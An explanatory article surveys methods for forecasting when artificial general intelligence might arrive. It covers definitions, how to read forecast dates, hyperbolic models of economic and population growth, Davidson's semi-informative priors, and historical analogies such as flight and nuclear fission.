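# When general AI might arrive: estimates from the history of technology and from measured progress

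## What is being predicted and how a forecast is stated

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that performs at or above human level across nearly all cognitive work. Since the 1950s, researchers have tried to predict when it will arrive, and their answers range from a few years to several centuries. Nobody has a track record in predicting this event, because it has never happened. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), a survey of 2,778 researchers, reports that no established method exists for making such judgments well. Forecasters therefore combine rough methods: they extend trends, look for similar events in the past, build economic models, test current systems and pool expert opinions.

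Part of forecasters' disagreement has little to do with AI itself, because two forecasters may mean different things by the arrival of general AI or may state the same belief in different ways.

### Names for the target

The term AGI seems to have started in a paper about arms races, *Nanotechnology and International Security* (Gubrud, 1997). There it meant AI that rivals the human brain in complexity and speed, reasons with general knowledge, and is "usable in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need a human mind. Shane Legg independently coined the same term in 2001 for a book by Ben Goertzel, according to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026). OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of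 AI research* (2025) collects many rival definitions, including a test that OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly agreed on, at least $100 billion in profits.

Other researchers define AGI by the abilities of a person. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines it as AI that matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. The paper divides cognition into ten parts worth 10% each and adapts tests that psychologists give to people. GPT-5, a leading model of 2025, scored 57% in total and 0% for storing new long-term memories. Burnell and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, also use ten faculties, but propose to rank a system against a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education. People use "human level" both for a system above the median on every faculty and for one at the 99th percentile on every faculty, but the second could arrive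 years after the first.

Surveys of researchers mostly ask about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), but they define it differently. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, polled four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013 about machines able to "carry out most human professions" at least as well as an ordinary person. A later series of surveys used a much stricter definition. In *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), HLMI arrives when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". A 2019 survey, reported in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), used HLMI to mean *human*-level machine intelligence and chose a definition in between, under which machines do over 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. The shared name causes mistakes. In *Artificial General Intelligence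 Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) attach Müller and Bostrom's wording to dates that respondents gave for the strictest definition.

Grace and colleagues also asked when full automation of labor would be possible, meaning that for any occupation, machines could be built to do it better and more cheaply than people. This resembles HLMI with occupations in place of tasks, but respondents expected it decades later than HLMI. For both questions, the researchers told respondents to ignore work where being human is itself an advantage, such as jury service, and to "Think feasibility, not adoption".

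A definition can be both too strict and too loose. The forecasting site Metaculus has a question on AGI whose definition includes general robotic abilities. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of expert forecasts, objects that robotics lags behind the rest of AI, so including it may make the forecast date too late. The definition also leaves out long independent projects and new scientific insight, so a system could meet it and still be unable to do most remote jobs.

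Transformative AI is defined by its consequences. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, written for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), defined it as AI that brings about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. A more detailed version listed several ways to qualify. One was AI that could do, at roughly human cost, the tasks that accounted for most of the world's full-time jobs or over half of its wages in 2016. Another was AI that could replace the scientists who develop a technology of comparable historical importance. Such a transition would be much larger than readers tend to picture. Muehlhauser, in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, charted six measures of human well-being and power across recorded history, and they changed far more after the industrial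 revolution than they did with the Black Death or either world war. Transformative AI need not be AGI, because a system that greatly speeds up a few sciences could qualify while failing at much that people do.

### Capability, use and social change

Even with a fixed definition of general AI, a forecast date may refer to any of three events, which Sarma and colleagues distinguish. First, the capability comes into existence, probably inside the company that built it. Then people use it widely in products and daily work. Finally, it measurably affects productivity, jobs or the balance of power between states.

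AI researchers usually forecast when AI will have a capability, while economists usually forecast when it will affect the economy. So a researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labor until 2045 may both be right. That would happen if a laboratory built AGI in 2029, firms spent the 2030s testing it and rearranging their work around it, and employment figures first moved clearly in 2046. Earlier technologies often took decades to spread, but software spreads faster than factory machinery, and Sarma and colleagues add that a capable enough AI might help with its own adoption.

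Specialists also confuse these events. Sarma and colleagues say the survey date for full automation of labor requires economic deployment, although the survey's instructions excluded deployment. Grace and colleagues think some of their respondents may have misread the question in the same way.

### Reading a date

A complete forecast spreads its probability over many years and includes some probability that the event never happens. Grace and colleagues asked each respondent for three pairs of a year and a probability, fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. The averaged curve gave a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. Most people quote the second date, the median, but it doesn't show how early the probability starts to build.

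An invented example shows how much a single date can hide. A forecaster at the end of 2026 believes the following about AGI:

| Years | Chance in each year | Chance in the period | Total by the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027–2028 | 3% | 6% | 6% |
| 2029–2030 | 7% | 14% | 20% |
| 2031–2035 | 4% | 20% | 40% |
| 2036–2045 | 2% | 20% | 60% |
| 2046–2075 | 0.5% | 15% | 75% |
| 2076–2125 | 0.1% | 5% | 80% |
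| Never | | 20% | |

The most likely single years are 2029 and 2030. The median is 2040, when the total probability reaches 50%. If we assume that AGI arrives at some point, the median drops to 2035, when the total reaches 40%, half of the 80% chance that it ever arrives. The average date on that assumption is about 2043. It is later than the median because AGI cannot arrive earlier than 2027 but can arrive a century later, and these late possibilities (the "long right tail") pull the average up. A reporter could truthfully summarize this forecast as 2029, 2035, 2040 or 2043.

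The median also moves later as time passes without AGI, even if there is no other news. If AGI has not arrived by the end of 2030, the forecaster removes the 20% probability assigned to the years up to then. Over those four years, the median moves five years later, to the end of 2045.

Newspapers have confused the median year with the most likely year. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published a scenario called AI 2027, named after the year its authors then thought most likely. Several newspapers later compared that year with the output of the group's new model, run at median settings, and so overstated the delay, as the group complained in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*.

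Quantiles, the dates by which a forecast reaches a given probability, avoid some of this trouble. In February 2026, according to 80,000 Hours, Metaculus forecasters averaged a 25% chance of AGI by 2029 and 50% by 2033. That implies a 25% chance that AGI arrives from 2030 through 2033, and a 50% chance that it arrives later or never.

Different people's answers also have a long tail. Müller and Bostrom asked each expert for the year by which HLMI had an even chance of existing. The median answer was 2040 and the mean was 2081, because experts could choose years as late as 5000 but none before 2012. Both figures leave out the people who ticked "never", about 4% for this question and over 16% when asked for the year by which the chance reached 90%. The share was far larger at a 2006 conference whose unpublished votes Müller and Bostrom obtained. There, 50 of 123 answers, about two fifths, were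 that machines would never simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and an average of the other dates would have left these out.

Forecasts often have further conditions. Müller and Bostrom told their experts to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, forecast that the Superhuman AI Researcher will likely arrive in 2027. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. Their forecast is conditional on "no substantial deliberate slowdown", so a later arrival would not refute it if governments had forced one.

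### Similar cases or a model of the technology

Forecasters get their probabilities in two broad ways. With the outside view, they start from the base rate in a reference class, a set of similar past cases, and set aside the details of AI. With the inside view, they start from the technology itself and consider which abilities are missing, what might supply them, and how quickly the inputs are growing.

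An outside view needs little expertise and anyone can check the arithmetic, but the choice of cases can decide the answer. Karnofsky notes that two transitions on the scale of the industrial revolution have happened in about 10,000 years, one of them in the last 300 or so. Counting both over 10,000 years suggests a 0.4% chance of another within 20 years, while counting only the one in the last 300 suggests nearly 7%.

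In 2016, Karnofsky estimated at least a 10% chance of transformative AI within 20years, relying mainly on the inside view. He drew on long discussions with three AI researchers, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt, about recent progress and the technical problems still to solve. Such reasoning can account for things a base rate misses, such as a sudden influx of people and money into the field, but it is hard for outsiders to check. Karnofsky admitted that his view rested on many undocumented conversations and that the three advisers were not a representative sample. A list of known problems also tends to omit those nobody has encountered yet.

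Much inside-view forecasting is about quantities of computation. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, such as a multiplication, and training compute is the total number of these operations used to train a model. (FLOPS, with a capital S, usually means operations per second, a measure of a machine's speed.) Better algorithms let a developer reach the same performance with less compute, which researchers call algorithmic progress. Gains in compute and algorithms multiply, so four times the compute with algorithms three times as efficient gives twelve times the effective compute. Compute appeals to forecasters because it is easier to count than ability, but Sarma and colleagues warn that the amount of compute does not determine what a system can do.

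### Where AI stands in December 2026

The best AI systems now work as agents, which pursue a goal through many steps with little supervision, and they often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. They write most of the code at the leading AI companies. According to Lifland and colleagues, METR, an independent evaluator, estimates that Anthropic is making AI progress about twice as fast as it used to, and guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. The systems' remaining weaknesses are harder to measure. In March 2026 Burnell and colleagues found large gaps in the available tests for attention, learning, social cognition and a system's knowledge of its own thinking. Robotics was still behind in early 2026, which matters for only some forecasting targets. A machine that cannot wire a house might count as AGI, but it would not meet the strict definition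 of HLMI, which covers "every task".

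## Extrapolating the growth of the world economy

One outside view uses the size of the world economy over thousands of years instead of data on AI systems. Gross world product (GWP), the value of everything the world produces in a year, has tended to grow faster as it has become larger. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, reports that growth first passed 0.03% a year around 5000 BCE, 0.3% around 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900. The first of these tenfold increases took over six thousand years and the next about five hundred. Extrapolating this pattern gives growth of 30% a year within decades. Some forecasters think AI is the most likely cause of growth that fast, which would make the pattern indirect evidence about when general AI will arrive.

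### Why the curve reaches infinity

Under exponential growth, an economy grows by the same percentage every year and always takes equally long to double. A slightly more general equation allows the percentage to change with size:

dY/dt = aY^(1+B)

Here Y is output, t is time, a is a positive constant, and B sets how strongly size speeds up growth. Dividing both sides by Y gives the growth rate, aY^B. If B is zero, the rate is always a, and growth is exponential. If B is above zero, the rate rises with output and growth is hyperbolic. Solving the equation for that case gives

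Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − Bgt)^(1/B)

where Y₀ is output today and g is today's growth rate. The bottom of the fraction shrinks to zero when t reaches 1/(Bg), and at that moment output is infinite.

When B is 1, each doubling of the economy takes half as long as the one before. If the next doubling takes 16 years, the following ones take 8, 4, 2, 1 and so on, so infinitely many doublings fit into 32 years. When B is 0.5, each doubling takes about 71% as long as the one before, and the economy reaches infinite size after about 55 years from the same 16-year start. A modest change in B therefore moves the date by decades. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* puts B at roughly 0.5 to 0.75 for the historical record. At 0.5, an economy growing by 1% a year would reach infinite size in 200 years.

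Real output cannot become infinite, so the equation must fail before the blow-up date. Forecasters take from it the possibility that growth becomes extremely fast before the equation fails.

### The population curve that ended in November 2026

In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, of the University of Illinois, fitted this kind of curve to world population. They used 24 estimates running from the time of Christ to 1958, and their formula for the number of people in year t was

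N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

"Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026", published in 1960, fitted a curve to estimates of past world population. The curve missed the estimates by only about 7% on average, and it reached infinity on the date in the title. The paper argued that human population growth could accelerate because people can communicate and cooperate, so a larger population may become better at supporting itself. Fruit flies in a milk bottle, by contrast, compete for food, so crowding slows their growth.

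The exact day was a joke. The population biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, that it was von Foerster's birthday and that the formula's margin of error was five and a half years either way. Time's report on the original paper, *Doomsday in 2026 A.D*, already said that von Foerster did not believe the population would become infinite. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, notes that the paper ends by discussing a "peoplo-stat", a sort of thermostat for population.

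The formula matched world population well for about three decades. *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026* (Shendruk, 2026) compared the two and found that they diverged in the 1990s. The population growth rate had already peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968, and it had halved by 2020, according to *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman, 2020), a study for Open Philanthropy. The formula gives about 205 billion people for the start of 2026. The actual population was around 8.3 billion, according to *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (DeGeurin, 2026).

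The fit failed because people changed how they responded to wealth. Through most of history, extra output meant more food and more surviving children. Around 1880, families in the richest countries began to have fewer children as incomes rose, and other countries later followed. This change, called the demographic transition, had barely affected world population totals by 1958. Von Foerster and his co-authors observed that they were extrapolating only 4% beyond their data, but two thousand years of close fit did not indicate that the mechanism behind it was about to change.

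The long record may not follow a single hyperbola. In *The Math of Human Population Growth and CO2 Emissions*, Yakovenko refitted it with data from 10,000 BCE to 2023. Population growth was exponential at first, then gradually became faster than exponential, and was hyperbolic only from around 1700. Extrapolating the hyperbola gives an infinite population in 2030, but Yakovenko expects population to peak around then instead.

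### From people to output

Output kept growing strongly after births began to fall, so later researchers tried the same exercise with GWP. They disagreed about its shape. Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, revised in 2000, described history as a few long periods of steady exponential growth, each much faster than the last. Hanson's preferred model gives these periods, or modes:

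| Mode | Time for output to double | When the mode became dominant |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BCE |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BCE |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 |

Each step made growth well over a hundred times faster. Another step of similar size would make the economy double every one to three weeks. In the abstract of a later version, Hanson gave the doubling time in days rather than years.

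The model is much less informative about when this would happen. If industry lasts for as many doublings of output as hunting or farming did, the next mode should have begun in 1976 or 1996. If the right comparison is the earlier growth of animal brains, the date is 2072, and a different way of counting doublings gives 2067, 2075 or 2120. When Hanson refitted the model using only data up to 1900, the doubling time for industry hardly changed, but the date when industry becomes dominant moved from 2020 to about 2060. Hanson concluded that the timing estimates were less reliable than the growth rates.

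Even the growth rates are somewhat doubtful. When Hanson wrote, the economy was doubling about every 15 years rather than every 6.3, which Hanson explained by a slow transition that was still under way. In the series Roodman used, GWP then took 19 years to double, from 2000 to 2019. The whole argument is also based on only two or three earlier transitions.

Roodman returned to the smooth hyperbola but added random shocks, because plagues, wars and inventions make output deviate from any curve. The effects of each shock carry forward, so a bad century delays later growth. The data begin in 10,000 BCE with output of $1.6 billion, calculated as four million people at $400 each, and end in 2019 with $73.6 trillion. Roodman simulated 10,000 histories from the starting point, and actual output mostly stayed between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the simulations.

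Starting from output in 10,000 BCE, the model gives 1527 as the median year in which growth explodes. Starting from output in 2019, the median is 2047, with a 95% confidence range for that median of 16 years either side, and the chance that growth never explodes is negligible. An updated version of the model in Roodman (2026), *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, also gives 2047.

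That range covers only the uncertainty about the median year and leaves out the random shocks that could make the blow-up come earlier or later. It also depends on the equation being right, and there are signs that it is not. Roodman tested the model by fitting it to the data before each date and predicting the next value. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was higher than at least 90% of the predictions, and all four values since 1990 were low relative to the predictions.

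Roodman's smooth curve fits recent growth poorly, and this makes a large difference to the predicted date of the blow-up. On the curve, output reaches $500 trillion ten years before the blow-up and $30.7 quadrillion one year before it, which implies that B is about 0.56. Output should then have been growing by more than 6% a year in 2019, but its doubling since 2000 implies an average of less than 4%. Using the observed rate in 1/(Bg), which gives the number of years remaining, moves the blow-up from 2047 to the late 2060s.

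Past acceleration could also be followed by a crash. When Roodman added natural resources that the economy uses up faster than they regrow, the simulated economy took off and then collapsed.

### How AI enters the argument

None of these series measures AI. Roodman calls AI "the most plausible channel" for another explosion, but that is a judgment about technology and does not come from the curve. Hanson's idea that computers would replace most human labor also came from outside the data, from other writers. In separate work based on progress within AI's subfields, he expected human-level AI to take centuries.

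Davidson supplied an economic theory to connect the two. Davidson asks whether GWP could grow by more than 30% a year before 2100, about ten times its present rate. In this theory, until about 1880, more ideas raised output, more output supported more people, and more people had more ideas. Ideas matter so much because many people can use the same idea at once. Doubling an economy's workers and machines doubles its output, because the new workers can use the existing designs. If technology also doubles, output quadruples.

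In Roodman's example, an economy starts with one unit of each input, including technology, and produces one unit of output a year. Over a generation it reinvests enough to double every input, so output rises to 4. It can now reinvest four times as much, which takes each input from 2 units to 6. Tripling the inputs multiplies output by nine, to 36. Growth speeds up even though the economy always reinvests the same share of its output.

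This loop broke when higher incomes stopped leading families to have more children. AI could restore it, because an economy can turn extra output into extra AI workers, which then produce more ideas and more output. AI that speeds up AI research is a narrower loop, and could start before the wider economy changes much. Davidson concludes that explosive growth by 2100 is "plausible but far from certain", and thinks stagnation is plausible too.

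This theory strengthens the case that AI could transform growth, but it makes the method less useful for predicting when AI will arrive. Roodman's model gives 2043 as the median first year of 30% growth, with an 80% range from 2034 to 2065. That estimate assumes that extra output still produces extra people, which Davidson says has not been true of developed countries since about 1880. If AI has to restore this feedback loop first, the date depends on when researchers build AI that can do so, which output figures from ancient Rome don't help predict.

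An explosion in economic growth need not involve AI either. For example, large-scale human cloning could in principle make population depend on output again. General AI could also exist for years before firms used it widely enough to affect world output.

Economists who forecast long-run growth mostly do not expect such rapid growth. In the most comprehensive survey Davidson found, every expert was at least 90% confident that output per person would grow by less than 5% a year on average up to 2100. The survey gave them growth rates for 1900 to 2000 but no information about the longer acceleration or about AI, so their answers are weak evidence on what AI would do.

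### Poor data, single revolutions and the slowdown

Ben Garfinkel, who studies AI governance, doubts that growth ever accelerated as smoothly as the equation requires. Much of the ancient data is guesswork. Estimates of output before 1800 are mostly population estimates multiplied by a subsistence income, and Roodman's first two data points are 5,000 years apart. Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, whose population figures many of these studies use, defended them by saying "we haven't just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often." A curve that fits such numbers closely may partly reflect the historians' assumptions.

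Garfinkel also proposes a different history, in which growth was low until a single slow change, centred on the industrial revolution, raised it to the modern rate. Farming may have brought a similar step thousands of years earlier. Growth that rises in steps like these has no blow-up date. Garfinkel argues that new ideas were not the main source of growth before the industrial revolution. If so, Davidson's loop, which depends on new ideas, was not the main driver of growth for most of the record.

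Davidson accepts that the rise in growth between 1500 and 1900 could be one slow step. Roodman's trouble with the nineteenth century supports Garfinkel here, and so does Yakovenko's finding that population growth became hyperbolic only around 1700.

The best evidence for the other side comes from the economist Michael Kremer, who compared five regions that had developed in isolation. Their ranking by level of technology in 1500 was the same as their ranking by population in 10,000 BCE, as one would expect if more people produce more ideas. A perfect match would happen by chance once in 120 times. But five regions is a very small sample, and Davidson concedes that Eurasia may have started with better plants and animals to domesticate.

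Even if Garfinkel is right, growth could step up again. Cold Takes' *A Note on Historical Economic Growth* leaves open whether modern growth came from continuous acceleration or from a new mode, and notes that a new mode would raise the question of whether an even faster one is possible. Davidson adds that anyone who rules this out has to explain why the steps should stop now. But this defence no longer provides a date for the next step, which leaves a forecaster with a base rate for rare transitions, such as Karnofsky's figures of 0.4% to nearly 7% for a 20-year period.

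Another objection is that world population growth has fallen since the late 1960s, and GWP growth has been lower than the hyperbolic models predict. Income per person in the leading economies has grown by a steady 2% or so a year since 1900, with some signs of slowing lately. Roodman replies that earlier slowdowns ended in bursts of innovation such as the Enlightenment. Davidson argues more specifically that growth stopped accelerating because the population loop had broken. By the same reasoning, growth will slow further this century unless AI prevents it, since new ideas are getting harder to find and the number of researchers will grow more slowly as population levels off. Roodman's 2026 paper calls growth of 2.5% a year or less a reasonable inside view, and offers the blow-up in 2047 as a challenge to it.

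### Tasks that hold back the rest

Economists disagree about whether growth would explode if AI could do most human work. In *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu find explosive growth plausible but think high confidence is unwarranted, because nobody knows how strictly governments would regulate AI, how quickly it would automate work, or how much physical bottlenecks would limit growth.

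The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* traces the explosive results to a fragile assumption. In the simplest model, once AI has replaced human labor, output depends only on capital, K, which includes the AI workers. Output is proportional to K^α, and the economy reinvests part of it. If α is even slightly below 1, the growth rate gradually falls. If α is above 1, output reaches infinity in a finite time, as it does in the equation above when B is positive. The criticism is fair, but steady growth is even more fragile, because it requires α to equal exactly 1. Davidson found that economists have struggled for decades to explain steady growth without relying on a similar coincidence.

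A deeper problem is that AI may not replace human labor everywhere. The economist Charles Jones and several co-authors have developed this argument, which they call "weak links" after the saying that a chain is only as strong as its weakest link. Suppose a product takes ten hours of work, and AI learns to do nine of them instantly and at no cost. The same workers can then make ten times as much. After that, output grows only as fast as people speed up the remaining hour of work, however much the AI improves.

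The size of this limit depends on how easily an economy can replace one kind of work with another, which economists measure by the elasticity of substitution. When it is above one, plentiful AI work can stand in for scarce human work, and growth can take off while people still do some tasks. When it is below one, the remaining human tasks absorb a growing share of spending and hold back total output. Jones and Christopher Tonetti, in recent work on past automation in the United States, conclude that tasks are "weak links", meaning that the elasticity is below one. In their model, AI speeds up growth, but only gradually, over decades.

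Weak links still allow a lot of growth. A tenfold gain spread over 30 years adds about 8% a year, more than double the present rate of world growth. If AI could do 99 of every 100 hours of work, the gain would be a hundredfold, or nearly 17% a year over the same period. Growth would later slow unless AI or robots took over the remaining tasks too.

AGI, which covers nearly all cognitive work, could leave building, nursing and repairs to people, and these might be the weak links that limit growth. Sustained growth of 30% a year probably requires something closer to the strict definition of HLMI, machines that can do every task, and requires firms to use them. AGI could arrive decades before that, so even if we knew when explosive growth would start, we could infer only that AGI would arrive by then, and only if AI caused the growth.

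## How long earlier research goals and inventions took

Other things that scientists and engineers set out to discover or build are a closer comparison for AGI than the growth of the world economy, which is at best an indirect guide. Forecasters have used the history of these efforts in several ways, from counting how often ambitious projects succeed to measuring how steadily prices fall.

### Seventy-one years without AGI

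In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, Davidson (2021) imagines a person who went into isolation in 1956, the year of the Dartmouth meeting that founded AI as a field. Each year this person learns only how much effort went into AI research and that nobody has built AGI yet. Davidson asks how likely this person should think AGI is in the coming years. AGI here means software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost.

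The calculation starts from a rule that Pierre-Simon Laplace devised to estimate the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow. It assumes that every year of research has the same unknown chance of producing AGI. Laplace began by treating every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely, which gives an average of 1/2. After n years without success, the chance for the next year is 1/(n + 2). After 64 such years, it is 1/66, and the chance of AGI within the following 16 years is 20%.

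Davidson rejects this answer because of where it starts. Under Laplace's rule, the researchers of 1956 had a 50% chance of building AGI in their first year and a 91% chance within ten. Ambitious research rarely goes that fast, so Davidson replaces 1/2 with a much smaller first-trial chance, 1/m. After n failed years, the chance of success in the next year is 1/(m + n), and the chance of success within the next k years is

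k / (m + n + k − 1)

The chance of failing in all k years is the product of the chances of failing in each year, which are (m + n − 1)/(m + n), then (m + n)/(m + n + 1), and so on. Each denominator cancels the next numerator, which leaves (m + n − 1)/(m + n + k − 1). Subtracting that from 1 gives the formula.

Davidson's best guess for m is 300. Seventy-one years passed without AGI from 1956 to the end of 2026, so the chance of AGI in the following 20 years is 20/(300 + 71 + 19), or about 5%.

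The 71 failures make little difference to this figure. In 1956 the same formula would have given 6.3% for the next 20 years. Someone who expected to wait centuries learns little from seven decades without success. Starting with Laplace's 1/2 would have made the 20-year estimate fall much further, from 95% to 22%. Davidson concludes that AI's long record of failure alone cannot justify a very low estimate. A forecaster who gives AGI a 1% chance by 2036 must have believed from the start that it would probably take many centuries.

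The distribution has a very long tail. If m is 300, the median date calculated in 1956 would have been 2254, and it is now 2396.

The next table applies the formula to the 20 years after 2026, with different values of m and two start dates for counting failures. Davidson considers 2000 because computing power comparable to the brain's became affordable around then, so earlier failures might be weak evidence.

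| First-trial chance (1/m) | Counting from 1956 | Counting from 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/50 | 14% | 21% |
| 1/100 | 11% | 14% |
| 1/300 | 5.1% | 5.8% |
| 1/1000 | 1.8% | 1.9% |

The start date matters only if m is small. People have wanted to automate their work for as long as they have worked, which could justify a much earlier start date. Counting every year equally from 5000 BCE cuts Davidson's estimate for 2036 from 4.2% to 0.2%. But an ancient year contained far less research than a modern one. When Davidson weighted the years by population, economic growth or technological progress, the period before 1956 counted as only 139 to 220 modern years, and the estimate rose to about 3%.

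### Where the 1 in 300 comes from

Davidson set m by comparing AGI with four reference classes. The one Davidson trusts most is ambitious technology that a serious scientific field is explicitly trying to build. The 11 successes Davidson lists took a median of 75 years. Because this list omits failed projects, Davidson also made a conservative estimate of a 25% chance of success within a century of effort, which corresponds to an m of 300. An optimistic estimate of 50% within 50 years gives an m of about 50.

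Technologies that transform work and society are much rarer. Davidson assumes that two such transformations have happened, and that the chance of another in a given year is proportional to that year's technological progress, so recent years count for more. This limits the first-trial chance of AGI to at most 1/130, because AGI would be one such technology and cannot be more likely than the whole group.

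Applying the same reasoning to other fields gives another limit on the first-trial chance. Davidson supposes that scientists were trying to build ten transformative technologies in 2020, and expects fewer than 0.5 of them, on average, to arrive in a decade. On that basis, the chance should be below 1/100.

The best data come from mathematics. The research group AI Impacts found that a notable unsolved conjecture had about a 1 in 170 chance of being solved in the next year. Davidson gives this evidence the least weight because proving a conjecture may have little in common with building AGI.

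Davidson calls all these arguments fairly weak and says a reasonable person could choose a value of m that differs by a factor of three or more. Dividing m by three raises the probability for the next 20 years from 5% to 11%, and multiplying m by three lowers the probability to 2%.

### Counting effort instead of years

A year in which many thousands of people work on AI should count for more than a year in which a few dozen do, so Davidson tried counting each 1% increase in the total years of work by AI researchers as a trial. Using percentages allows for diminishing returns, since one more year of work adds less to a field that has already had a million years of it.

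If the total grew by 4.3% a year, the average for American research from 1930 to 2014, this method would give the same answer as counting calendar years. But the number of peer-reviewed papers, Davidson's preferred measure of AI research, grew by about 11% a year. At that rate, each year contains more trials, and the chance of AGI by 2036 rises from 4% to 8%.

Davidson also counted each 1% increase in the compute used for the largest training run as one attempt at AGI. The price of compute fell by a factor of about 100 billion between 1956 and 2020, while spending on the largest runs grew to several million dollars. The chance of AGI by 2036 would be 7% if that spending reached $100 million by then, and 13% if it reached $100 billion. Adding estimates based on the computation in brains and in evolution raised Davidson's central figure for this approach to 15%.

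Davidson then combined the three ways of counting, gave a 10% initial weight to AGI being impossible, and reduced the weight of any version that had given a high probability to AGI before 2020. This produced an 8% chance of AGI by 2036 and a 20% chance by 2100. Cautious inputs gave 1% and 5%, and aggressive inputs gave 18% and 35%. In a review of forecasting models, the research group Epoch AI reported that its staff trusted Davidson's model more than any other outside-view model, but less than a model based on biological computation.

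### What the calculation leaves out

The person in isolation never sees an AI system, so the method leaves out how close researchers are to AGI and how fast they are getting closer. Davidson accepts this, and accepts that some people will consider the omitted evidence the most important there is, but replies that the result is only a starting point. Someone who arrives at 5% can then ask whether the omitted evidence supports a higher or lower probability.

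In 2021 Davidson thought the near-term figures were too high, because the best systems were nowhere near AGI. Readers who were sure AGI would not arrive by 2025 could count the years until then as failures in advance, which lowered the central estimate for 2036 from 8% to 4.6%. Those years have now passed, and AI systems have become far more capable. But the formula treats each year since 2020 as a failure, regardless of how much AI has improved.

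Davidson also says the method is not worth using when people can measure the rate of progress towards a goal, as with the number of transistors on a chip, or when clear signs would appear well before success, as with a colony on Mars. Today's AI agents look much like such signs. The 5% estimate is still a useful answer to someone who gives AGI almost no probability because most grand predictions fail, but it is a poor guide to whether AGI will take five years or thirty.

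A commenter on *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"*, an explanation of Davidson's work, objected that AGI has no clear "first trial", so its probability is meaningless. Davidson argues that the trials are only a convenient way to spread probability over the total effort needed, and that a different spread would give similar answers.

When Davidson assumed instead that AGI requires several independent breakthroughs, but kept the chance of success in the first century the same, the estimated chance of AGI by 2036 rose from 4.2% to 5.4% with two breakthroughs and 6.9% with a hundred. These estimates assume that nobody knows how many breakthroughs are still missing. If researchers know that three independent ones are missing, and have tried and failed to make each of them since 1956, the chance of making all three by 2036 is only 0.8%, even starting from Laplace's generous 1/2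 for each.

### Flight and the nuclear chain reaction

Many people argue from a single invention, such as the airplane. On October 9, 1903, two days after Samuel Langley's flying machine fell into the Potomac River, a New York Times editorial suggested that building one that worked might take between one million and ten million years. Wilbur and Orville Wright flew that December. Wilbur later recalled telling Orville in 1901 that people would not fly for fifty years, so even an inventor two years from success could misjudge the date by decades.

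How long it took to invent the aeroplane depends on when one starts counting. The Wrights began serious work in 1899 and flew four years later, but George Cayley had sketched an aircraft with fixed wings a century earlier, and people had tried to fly by jumping off towers long before that. The end date is also unclear. Grace (2020) notes in *Discontinuous progress in history* that the first aeroplanes flew only hundreds of feet, and that nobody crossed the Atlantic nonstop until 1919. A forecaster who uses flight as a base rate for AGI has to choose both dates.

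In *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* (2021), Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote AI 2027, uses the history of flight to dispute a common argument that AGI will take a long time. The argument is that the brain is complex, mysterious and far more efficient than artificial neural networks, so copying what it does seems very hard. Kokotajlo replies that evolution tends to produce complex, mysterious and efficient things even when a simple, wasteful design would work almost as well for human purposes. Birds are also complex, mysterious and efficient, but engineers achieved flight without building flapping wings or matching a bird's efficiency.

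This is a good answer to one argument for a late date, because it shows that the brain's complexity need not be an obstacle. But there may be other obstacles, so it doesn't imply an early date.

The same history can also support a different lesson. *Brains, planes, blimps, and algorithms* points out that the Wrights spent a lot of time studying birds, then developed simple models of lift and tested them in wind tunnels. A plane has wings, and in that respect it is closer to a bird than to a blimp. By this analogy, AI researchers may have to learn some principles from the brain, even if they can ignore most of its details. Further study of the Wrights' work can't settle which lesson applies to AI.

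Nuclear energy is the other example people often cite. In a speech in September 1933, Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, dismissed the idea of getting useful power from atoms as "moonshine". Leo Szilard read a newspaper report of the speech and, by his own account, soon thought of a chain reaction, in which each neutron that strikes a nucleus releases more neutrons to strike others. Szilard did not know of an element that would do this. Chemists in Berlin found one by accident in December 1938, when they split uranium, and Enrico Fermi's team ran the first reactor in Chicago on December 2, 1942.

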